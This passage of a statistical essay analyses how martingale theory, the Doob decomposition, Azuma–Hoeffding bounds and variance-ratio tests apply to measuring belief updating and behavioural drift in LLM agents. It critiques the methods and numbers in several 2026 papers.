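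If beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and errors have one of 0.1, the slope for a rational agent is $-0.01/0.05=-0.2$. Noise therefore makes a rational agent appear to overreact. It can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, and it may have made them smaller. At that noise level, a measured slope of 0.10 would mean a true slope of about 0.38.

A more serious problem is that the judge measures expressed belief. People often begin an argument with hedges and end with a verdict, and models have learned from such writing. If a model's wording gets firmer while its belief stays the same, the judge will record high scores rising and low ones falling. Five other raters, including two humans, had correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 with the main judge, GPT-4o, but this agreement doesn't rule out the problem because they all read the same words.

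A first estimate that is too cautious has a similar effect. Suppose a model begins at 0.7 for claims that are true 80% of the time and at 0.3 for claims that are true 20% of the time, then works out the right answer. Its beliefs move by $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ on average, so the slope is $+0.5$, and its forecasts improve. If it begins at 0.9 and 0.1 for claims that are true 70% and 30% of the time, the slope is $-0.5$. The sign of the slope depends on whether the first estimate was too cautious or too confident, even if the reasoning that follows is flawless.

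The case for entrenchment therefore depends on the link to forecast error. If the positive slopes came from cautious first estimates, they should accompany better forecasts, but in the forecasting domain they accompanied worse ones. This evidence is missing for paper reviews and r/ChangeMyView, where the slopes were largest.

A slope of zero would not prove that beliefs are a martingale. If every belief rises by 0.1, the slope is zero but the change is entirely predictable, though it would show up in the intercept $\beta_0$. If beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 rise by 0.1 on average and beliefs of 0.5 fall by 0.2, then with equal numbers of each, both the slope and the average change are zero, even though the current belief still predicts the change. Entrenchment on some questions can also cancel overreaction on others. The regression also uses only the current belief, so it can miss changes that are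 predictable from the rest of the history.

### Agents that collect their own evidence

He and colleagues studied reasoning without new outside evidence, whereas *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that choose experiments and see the results. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 searched for the best protein variant, catalyst or reaction conditions over ten rounds, with results drawn from existing datasets. A judge model read the reasoning in each round and estimated how likely the agent thought each ingredient was to belong to the best combination. The analysis covers 1,350 searches and 13,484 pieces of reasoning.

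Akke and colleagues derived the noise bias given above and a correction for it. They replace the current measured belief with the one before it, whose error doesn't enter the latest change:

$$\tilde M=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(b_{t+1}-b_t,\;b_{t-1})}{\mathrm{Cov}(b_t,\;b_{t-1})}.$$

They also computed excess movement, the sum of squared belief changes minus the reduction in uncertainty. It averages zero for a Bayesian, for the same reason that the number of large swings is limited. They checked both measures by simulating a perfect Bayesian in 300 searches and adding noise to its beliefs.

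| Measure for a simulated Bayesian | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Martingale slope | −0.035 | +0.002 |
| Excess movement | +0.024 | −0.001 |

After correction, the language models still had negative slopes and positive excess movement at every step. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as after later ones. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to new data, which is the opposite of entrenchment. The result was the same when they inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose, and when they disguised the chemistry as lists of cars, animals and trees.

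Overconfident starting beliefs could produce the same pattern. A model that sounds certain before it has any data and then corrects itself will show a negative slope and a large first move, even if it weighs the data properly. The check with the simulated Bayesian doesn't cover this case, because the Bayesian faced problems drawn from its own prior, which made its predictions right by design. The beliefs that the judge extracted were clearly overconfident, and Akke and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models or the judge caused this. The correction also assumes that the judge's errors are independent from round to round, which fails if the judge misreads a phrase that a model keeps using.

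Models also do not always overreact to evidence. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models evidence that conflicted with their earlier conclusions and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. The bias was negligible for Qwen3-32B with extended thinking. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) gave seven models evidence over many turns. Larger models accumulated the evidence better, but their updates only occasionally matched those of a Bayesian.

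*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in games with hidden information, models' belief changes correlated less with the correct Bayesian changes as the games went on. This was true both for stated beliefs and for those read from the models' internal activity. A slope estimated over the first few rounds may therefore not hold later in the same session.

All of these tests can miss a fault that matters a great deal for agents, which is confirmation bias in choosing what evidence to look for. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies this bias rather than bias in interpreting evidence. An agent's choice of test, like the gambler's choice of stake, affects how far the belief can move but not its average direction. In the parser example, an informative test moves the belief from 0.30 to either 0.63 or 0.10, and a test that would pass wherever the bug is leaves it at 0.30. The average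 is 0.30 in both cases. An agent that runs only uninformative tests could therefore hold a mistaken belief for a whole session without breaking the martingale condition at any step.

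## Separating predictable drift from fair-game noise

A drift score measures how far an agent's behaviour or output is from some reference, such as its KL divergence from another model. Unlike a Bayesian's belief in a fixed claim, a drift score doesn't have to be a martingale. Most drift scores contain both predictable drift and noise, so the practical task is to separate them.

### The Doob decomposition

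Joseph Doob, whose convergence theorem limits how long a belief can keep swinging, also proved that every random sequence with finite averages is the sum of a predictable part and a martingale. If $H_t$ is the record up to step $t$, then

$$X_n=X_0+A_n+M_n,$$

$$A_n=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\mathbb{E}[X_{t+1}-X_t\mid H_t],\qquad M_n=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big(X_{t+1}-\mathbb{E}[X_{t+1}\mid H_t]\big).$$

$A_n$ is the sum of the changes expected at each step from the record so far, and $M_n$ is the sum of the differences between the actual and expected changes. This split is unique if $A_n$ starts at zero and is always known one step ahead. If there were two such splits, the difference between their $A_n$ terms would be a martingale whose next value is already known, so it would stay at zero.

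Suppose a score tends to return to 10, and each step removes on average a fifth of the remaining gap. The score goes from 15 to 13 and then to 14. From 15 the expected change is $-1$ and the actual change is $-2$, so the surprise is $-1$. From 13 the expected change is $-0.6$ and the actual change is $+1$, so the surprise is $+1.6$. Over the two steps, the expected changes add up to $A = -1.6$ and the surprises add up to $M = +0.6$, which together give the total change of $-1$.

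For a pure martingale, the predictable drift $A_n$ is always zero. A martingale therefore cannot represent an agent that steadily gets worse, but it can represent the noise around that decline. The split between drift and noise also depends on what the record includes.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) applies this split to training. It writes the log-probability that a model gives to a correct answer as its starting value, plus the expected changes, plus a martingale. The paper calls the expected changes "deterministic drift", but they are conditional on each run's past, so they can differ between runs. A bound on the martingale therefore limits how far a run can deviate from its own predictable path, which may not be the average path over all runs.

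A flat score can also have a large predictable part. Suppose the score that returns to 10 receives a random shock at each step, with a standard deviation of 1. The score's long-run standard deviation is only 1.7, but after 1,000 steps the accumulated shocks $M_n$ have a standard deviation of about 32. The predictable part has cancelled nearly all of the shocks' movement.

### How far noise can carry a score

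The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits the martingale part. If each surprise $Y_t$ averages zero given the past and is never larger than $B$ in either direction, then

$$\Pr\big(|M_n|\ge u\big)\le 2e^{-u^2/(2nB^2)}\quad\text{for any } u>0.$$

*SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a paper on web agents, proves this in three steps. First, for any number $\theta$, the average of $e^{\theta Y_t}$ given the past is at most $e^{\theta^2B^2/2}$. Second, multiplying these bounds over $n$ steps shows that the average of $e^{\theta S}$ is at most $e^{n\theta^2B^2/2}$, where $S$ is the sum of the surprises $Y_t$. Third, for positive $\theta$, Markov's inequality implies that $S$ reaches $u$ with probability at most $e^{-\theta u+n\theta^2B^2/2}$, which is smallest at $\theta=u/(nB^2)$. The same argument for negative sums gives the factor of 2. The surprises don't have to be independent, and their size may depend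 on the past as long as it never exceeds $B$.

Over 1,000 steps with surprises of at most 0.1, setting the right side to 5% gives

$$u=0.1\sqrt{2\times1{,}000\times\ln 40}\approx 8.6 .$$

A predictable push of 0.02 per step adds 20 over the same session. A martingale with steps of at most 0.1 has at most about a 4 in a billion chance of moving that far. The total push grows in proportion to $n$ and the noise limit in proportion to $\sqrt n$, so the push exceeds the noise limit after about 185 steps.

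The limit of 8.6 also applies to the greatest distance reached at any point in the first 1,000 steps, so an operator can check the score against it throughout the session. Crossing the limit would be good evidence of predictable drift, provided that 0.1 is the largest possible surprise.

The inequality is often useless for a score that always lies between 0 and 1. If one step can differ from its expected value by as much as 1, the bound after 1,000 steps is 86. The bound is more useful for totals that accumulate over a session.

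### Bounds for agents that call tools

*Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the inequality to such a total for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between language models and external tools. A short version appeared at AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents.

They score each response for distortion, from 0 (faithful) to 1:

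$$\Delta_t=(1-w)\,d_{\text{facts}}+w\,d_{\text{meaning}},\qquad D(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t .$$

The first part, $d_{\text{facts}}$, is 1 minus the ratio of the weight of the facts shared by the response and the reference to the weight of all facts in either. The second part, $d_{\text{meaning}}$, is $(1-\cos)/2$, where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between numerical encodings of the two texts. If the reference has three facts and a response gives two of them plus a wrong one, all with equal weight, $d_{\text{facts}}$ is $1-2/4$, or 0.5. With a cosine of 0.8, $d_{\text{meaning}}$ is 0.1, so the distortion at $w=0.5$ is 0.3.

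$D(T)$ can never fall, so it is not a martingale unless every response is perfect. The martingale in the paper is a forecast of the final total,

$$Z_t=\mathbb{E}[D(T)\mid H_t].$$

A forecast of this kind is a martingale for any quantity with a finite average, for the same reason that a Bayesian's belief is. A correct forecast of a disaster is also a martingale, so the fair-game property does not by itself keep errors from growing, although Fan and colleagues describe it as "intuitively preventing errors from spiraling uncontrollably".

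The argument rests mainly on an assumption about how quickly the influence of a response fades. If two copies of a run are identical through step $t$ but receive different responses at step $t+1$, the assumption is that their later randomness can be paired so that their distortions at step $t+k$ differ by at most $\alpha(\beta b)^{k-2}$ for $k\ge2$. The constant $\alpha$ is at most 1, $\beta$ sets the rate of decay, and $b$ is the largest number of later queries that one response directly influences. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.7$ and $b=1$, the distortions differ by at most 0.7 at $k=3$ and 0.06 at $k=10$.

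Adding these limits shows that one new response can move the forecast by at most $1+C$, where $C=\alpha/(1-\beta b)$. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then gives, for any probability $\eta$,

$$\mathbb{P}\Big[D(T)-\mathbb{E}D(T)\ge(1+C)\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\eta)}\Big]\le\eta .$$

The assumption excludes lasting damage. Suppose half of all sessions overwrite an important file at the first step and have a distortion of 0.9 at every later step, while the others have 0.1. After 1,000 steps the totals are about 900 and 100, so half the sessions are about 400 above the average and half are about 400 below it. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.7$ and $b=1$, the theorem would allow at most 5% of sessions to be more than 335 above the average. Agents that copy old mistakes from their context could break the assumption in the same way.

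No response can add more than 1 to the total $D(T)$, so $D(T)$ is at most $T$ whether or not influence fades. Fan and colleagues state that their result rules out exponential growth in error, but this bound already does. Linear growth isn't a sign of behavioural drift, because $D(T)$ also grows linearly when an agent's answers are equally distorted from start to finish.

### What the tool experiments tested

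The experiments used Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The models called two tools with stored answers, one for 5,000 general facts and one for market data. Each chain of calls started with a template question, and each later query depended on earlier responses with probability $\beta$. Over 50 chains per model, the total distortion after ten calls averaged 5.26 for Qwen, 4.92 for Llama and 5.33 for Mistral.

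All these averages lie below the plotted limits of about 9, but those limits do not come from the theorem. At $\beta=0.7$ and $\alpha=1$, the theorem's 95% margin at ten steps is 33.5, although the total cannot exceed 10. With an average distortion of 0.5 per step, the theorem rules out no possible total until a chain is about 450 steps long, and the longest chains had 60 steps.

Fan and colleagues narrow the limits by replacing $(1+C)^2$, which is 18.8, with a "calibrated" value of about 1.1. They correctly argue that a response near the end of a chain has fewer later steps to influence, but accounting for this at every step lowers the ten-step margin only from 33.5 to 26.4.

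The plotted limits also seem narrower than the calibrated formula allows. The formula gives a margin of at least 7.7 at ten steps, but the plotted limit for Mistral, 8.83, is only 4.4 above ten times that model's first-step rate of 0.44.

The spread of the totals is better evidence that random deviations grow slowly. For Mistral, the standard deviation rose from 0.44 after 10 calls to 0.68 after 60, whereas growth in proportion to $\sqrt T$ would have taken it to 1.08. However, the 60-call figure comes from only six chains, and the deterministic tools removed one source of variation.

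Autocorrelations between distortions gave estimates of $\beta$ from 0.68 to 0.71, close to the 0.7 that the experimenters had built into the queries. This is a reasonable check on the simulation, but it doesn't show how fast influence fades in working agents. The advice to check facts against a trusted source about every nine steps also comes from the built-in 0.7, since nine is the first whole number $n$ for which $0.7^n$ is below 0.05. None of the reported experiments varied the interval between checks.

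Two other results reflect the measure more than the agents. Raising $w$ from 0 to 1 lowered distortion by about 80%, which Fan and colleagues attribute to paraphrases that count as errors under exact fact matching. The change makes the score more lenient without making the agent more accurate. For Mistral, raising the noise level in tool outputs from 0 to 0.2 increased the total after 30 calls only from 15.89 to 15.96. Either the model handled corrupted data very well or the score was barely sensitive to it.

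### Scores that stay near a level

Many drift scores have a fixed range and do not accumulate. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines one between 0 and 1. By default, it gives 60% weight to failure to comply with the agent's rules and 40% to how far the mix of the agent's recent actions is from that of a compliant reference session.

A score like this can't keep fluctuating and also be a martingale. For any score with a finite variance,

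$$\mathrm{Var}(X_{t+1})=\mathrm{Var}(X_t)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_t,\,X_{t+1}-X_t)+\mathrm{Var}(X_{t+1}-X_t).$$

In a martingale the covariance is zero, so every change adds to the variance, and a score with a fixed range would run out of room, just as a belief would. If the variance instead stays constant, the covariance must be negative, and the slope of a regression of the next change on the present level is

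$$b=-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X_{t+1}-X_t)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_t)}.$$

Any score that varies but keeps a steady spread therefore has a negative slope. High values tend to fall and low ones to rise. This mean reversion doesn't require any corrective process inside the agent. If successive scores are independent draws from one distribution, the slope is $-1$, because the expected next score is the mean whatever the current score is.

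The way a score is calculated can also create mean reversion. The second part of Bhardwaj and colleagues' score uses a sliding window of recent actions. Suppose a simpler score is the share of the last 20 steps that broke a rule, and the agent breaks a rule at 10% of steps regardless of its past. If the step about to leave the window broke a rule, the score will fall by 0.045 on average. If it didn't, the score will rise by 0.005 on average. Anyone with the log can therefore partly predict the score's next change, even though the agent has no memory.

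Users' messages may set the level to which a score returns. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures a model's position along a direction in its internal activity, with higher positions associated with the usual assistant persona. Across 15,000 user messages for each model, the content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next response's position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous response.

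If each message added a lasting shift to the model's position, we would expect messages to predict changes in position better than they predict position itself. The result instead fits a position that depends mostly on the current message, so a run of emotional or philosophical messages could keep a model away from its usual persona even if their effects don't accumulate. But accumulation is still possible, because the latest message also reflects the earlier conversation, and some of its predictive power may come from that.

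### Divergence from GPT-4.1

Dongre and colleagues make the most explicit claim that drift settles at a level. Their recurrence includes a push that depends on the current divergence. Their rewriting task asks for exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, within a word limit. Later turns add conflicting requests, such as a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. In the reminder condition, the researchers restate the original constraints at turns 3 and 6.

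The paper regresses the next change in divergence on the current divergence and describes a negative slope $b$ as a "restoring force" towards $D^*$, the level at which the expected change is zero. The last column below divides each slope by its standard error, calculated from the published share of variance explained and the number of data points.

| Model | Reminders | Slope $b$ | Level $D^*$ | Slope ÷ standard error |
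|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 1.8 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | 0.6 | −2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | 14.8 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | 15.7 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | 20.4 | −3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | 17.6 | −2.4 |

A slope of $b$ means that a fraction $1+b$ of the current gap from $D^*$ remains at the next turn. For Llama 3.1 70B this fraction is nearly zero, so an unusually divergent turn hardly helps predict the next one, as expected if the divergence is independent noise around a fixed level.

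The GPT-4.1 rows are a useful control because the tested model is also the reference. If both read the same text, their divergence should be zero at every turn. But the fit without reminders has a level of 1.8 and residuals with a standard deviation of 2.7, so the measurements seem to contain a good deal of noise. Its slope is −0.96, close to that of the 70B model, even though there should be no drift to correct.

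With reminders, the fitted level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B version, so the paper's description of a consistent downward shift is wrong. Even the 8B result is doubtful, because a slope of −2.44 would turn a gap of 1 from that level into −1.44, then 2.09, then −3.01. The fitted process would swing more and more widely and never settle at 17.6.

The paper's theoretical bound also has a problem, because it can require a distance to be negative. It limits the distance from the level to the sum of two terms. The first is $\lambda^t$ times the starting distance, which shrinks towards zero because $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The second is $(\epsilon-\bar\delta)/(1-\lambda)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest possible noise and $\bar\delta$ is the average strength of the reminders. If reminders are stronger than the noise, which is the case Dongre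 and colleagues use to explain a lower level, the second term is negative and the bound eventually falls below zero.

The second experiment gives more direct evidence that reminders help, because its comparisons don't depend on assuming a restoring force. In τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, the tested models played the customers and received reminders of their goals at turns 4 and 7. Average divergence fell by 7% for Llama 3.1 8B, 6% for Qwen2 7B and 12% for Llama 3.1 70B. A judge model's ratings of how well the customers kept to their goals and profiles rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

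### Negative slopes from a random walk

In short conversations, the regression has so few data points that it finds mean reversion even in a fair game. Dongre and colleagues appear to fit each regression to seven points, the changes among eight turns. The rank correlations they publish beside their fits are all multiples of 1/28, which is what seven points without ties give.

The smallest useful example is a score that starts at 0 and takes three steps, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. By symmetry, we only need to list the four equally likely paths that start with $+1$.

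| Changes | Levels before each change | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 |
| +1, +1, −1 | 0, 1, 2 | −1 |
| +1, −1, +1 | 0, 1, 0 | −2 |
| +1, −1, −1 | 0, 1, 0 | −1 |

The true slope is zero, but the fitted slope averages $-1$ and is never positive. The regression measures each level relative to the average level of the same short path. Unless they come at the end, a path's highest point can only be followed by a fall and its lowest point only by a rise. These turning points push the fitted slope down, which looks like a pull towards the middle.

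*Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (2020) calls the usual estimates "severely biased" in small samples and traces corrections for this bias to 1954 papers by Kendall and by Marriott and Pope. Let $\rho=1+b$ be the share of a gap that remains after one step. When the analyst estimates the level from $n$ changes, the average error in $\rho$ is roughly $-(1+3\rho)/n$. When the level is known in advance, the error is only about $-2\rho/n$, as given in *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Improved Prediction Intervals* (2009).

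The first formula is unreliable for a random walk, where $\rho=1$, but simulation gives the bias. With normally distributed steps, the average fitted slope is about −0.53 for seven changes and −0.45 for nine. For independent noise around a fixed level, the formula gives an average slope of about −1.14 for seven changes.

The usual significance cutoffs don't apply to a random walk. With seven points, an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level requires a slope at least 2.0 standard errors below zero, and five of the six fits pass. The Dickey–Fuller test, which is designed to detect mean reversion against a random walk, requires about 3.5 standard errors for a series this short, and only Llama 3.1 8B without reminders narrowly passes.

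Dongre and colleagues report that $b$ stayed negative when they resampled their conversations. Resampling measures how much an estimate varies, but every resample has the same bias. Averaging separate fits to a thousand eight-turn random walks would likewise give a precise estimate of −0.53, though the true value is zero.

All six published slopes are steeper than −0.53, and four lie between −0.96 and −1.25. They favour noise around a level over a random walk, although the runs share a task and a reference, so they are not six independent tests. The slopes can't rule out slow deterioration. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4.3, as in the 70B fit without reminders, a straight-line trend fitted over eight turns has a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 units per turn. A true rise of one unit per turn could easily go undetected, even though it would add 100 units over 100 turns.

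### The variance-ratio test

A longer record allows a more informative comparison. In a martingale, surprises at different steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If the size of the steps is stable, the variance of a five-step change is five times that of a one-step change. *Blindfolded monkeys or financial analysts* (2019) applies this idea to share prices with a test that Lo and MacKinlay published in 1988. The variance ratio at a horizon of $q$ steps is

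$$\mathrm{VR}(q)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X_{t+q}-X_t)}{q\,\mathrm{Var}(X_{t+1}-X_t)}.$$

A ratio of 1 is consistent with a fair game. A ratio below 1 indicates that later changes tend to undo earlier ones, and a ratio above 1 indicates that later changes tend to continue in the same direction.

A first-order autoregression is a score that keeps a fraction $\rho$ of its gap from a level at each step and receives a new independent shock. Once it has settled into its long-run spread, the variance of its $q$-step change is $2(1-\rho^q)$ times the variance of the score, so

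$$\mathrm{VR}(q)=\frac{1-\rho^q}{q(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho=0.8$, the ratio at five steps is $(1-0.328)/(5\times0.2)$, or 0.67.

*Unexpected volatility and intraday serial correlation* gives the test's large-sample distribution. If the noise has constant variance, the standard error at five steps is about $\sqrt{4.8/N}$ for $N$ one-step changes. With seven changes, the standard error is 0.83, larger than the 0.33 gap between 0.67 and 1. Seven changes also contain only three overlapping five-step changes. The next table gives the number of changes needed for an 80% chance of rejecting a fair game at the 5% level.

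| Share of gap kept per step, $\rho$ | Horizon $q$ | Variance ratio | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.20 | about 60 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.67 | about 350 |
| 0.98 | 5 | 0.96 | about 24,500 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.64 | about 3,800 |

Detecting a weak pull requires both a long session and a long horizon. An analyst who tries several horizons must also correct for the extra chances of a false alarm. *Synchronization Reveals Market Structure That Classical Randomness Tests Cannot Detect* (2026) uses horizons of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps and divides the significance level by four. It also uses a version of the test that allows the noise to change in size. An analyst studying an agent's log would need this version too, because a step that rewrites a whole file may move a score much more than a step that reads one line.

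The number of measurements matters as well as the length of the session. Ding and colleagues probed a session of 9,643 steps at 12 positions, which gives only 11 changes between consecutive measurements. A test at five steps would need several hundred equally spaced measurements, each taken on a copy of the session that is then discarded. A record of compactions would let the analyst check separately whether the score jumps when the context shrinks.

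Measurement error can look like mean reversion here too. If a judge's errors are independent and have about 35% of the variance of the true one-step changes, the scores of a random walk also have a variance ratio of 0.67 at five steps. Longer horizons help distinguish the two explanations. At 20 steps, the ratio is 0.61 for the random walk with errors and 0.25 for the autoregression with $\rho=0.8$. Scoring several replies at each position would also help, since the spread of their scores shows how large the errors are.

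The test usually misses a constant push, which is an important form of drift. Analysts usually subtract the average change before computing the variances, so a score with a constant push and independent noise still has a ratio of 1. Detecting the push requires a separate test of whether the average change is zero. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and a push of $d$ per step, an 80% chance of detection takes about $7.84\,(\sigma/d)^2$ steps. For a push of 0.02 and noise of 0.1, this is about 200 steps. With the same noise and the push of 0.001 from the opening section's example, it is 78,400 steps, roughly eight times the length of the session that Ding and colleagues probed.
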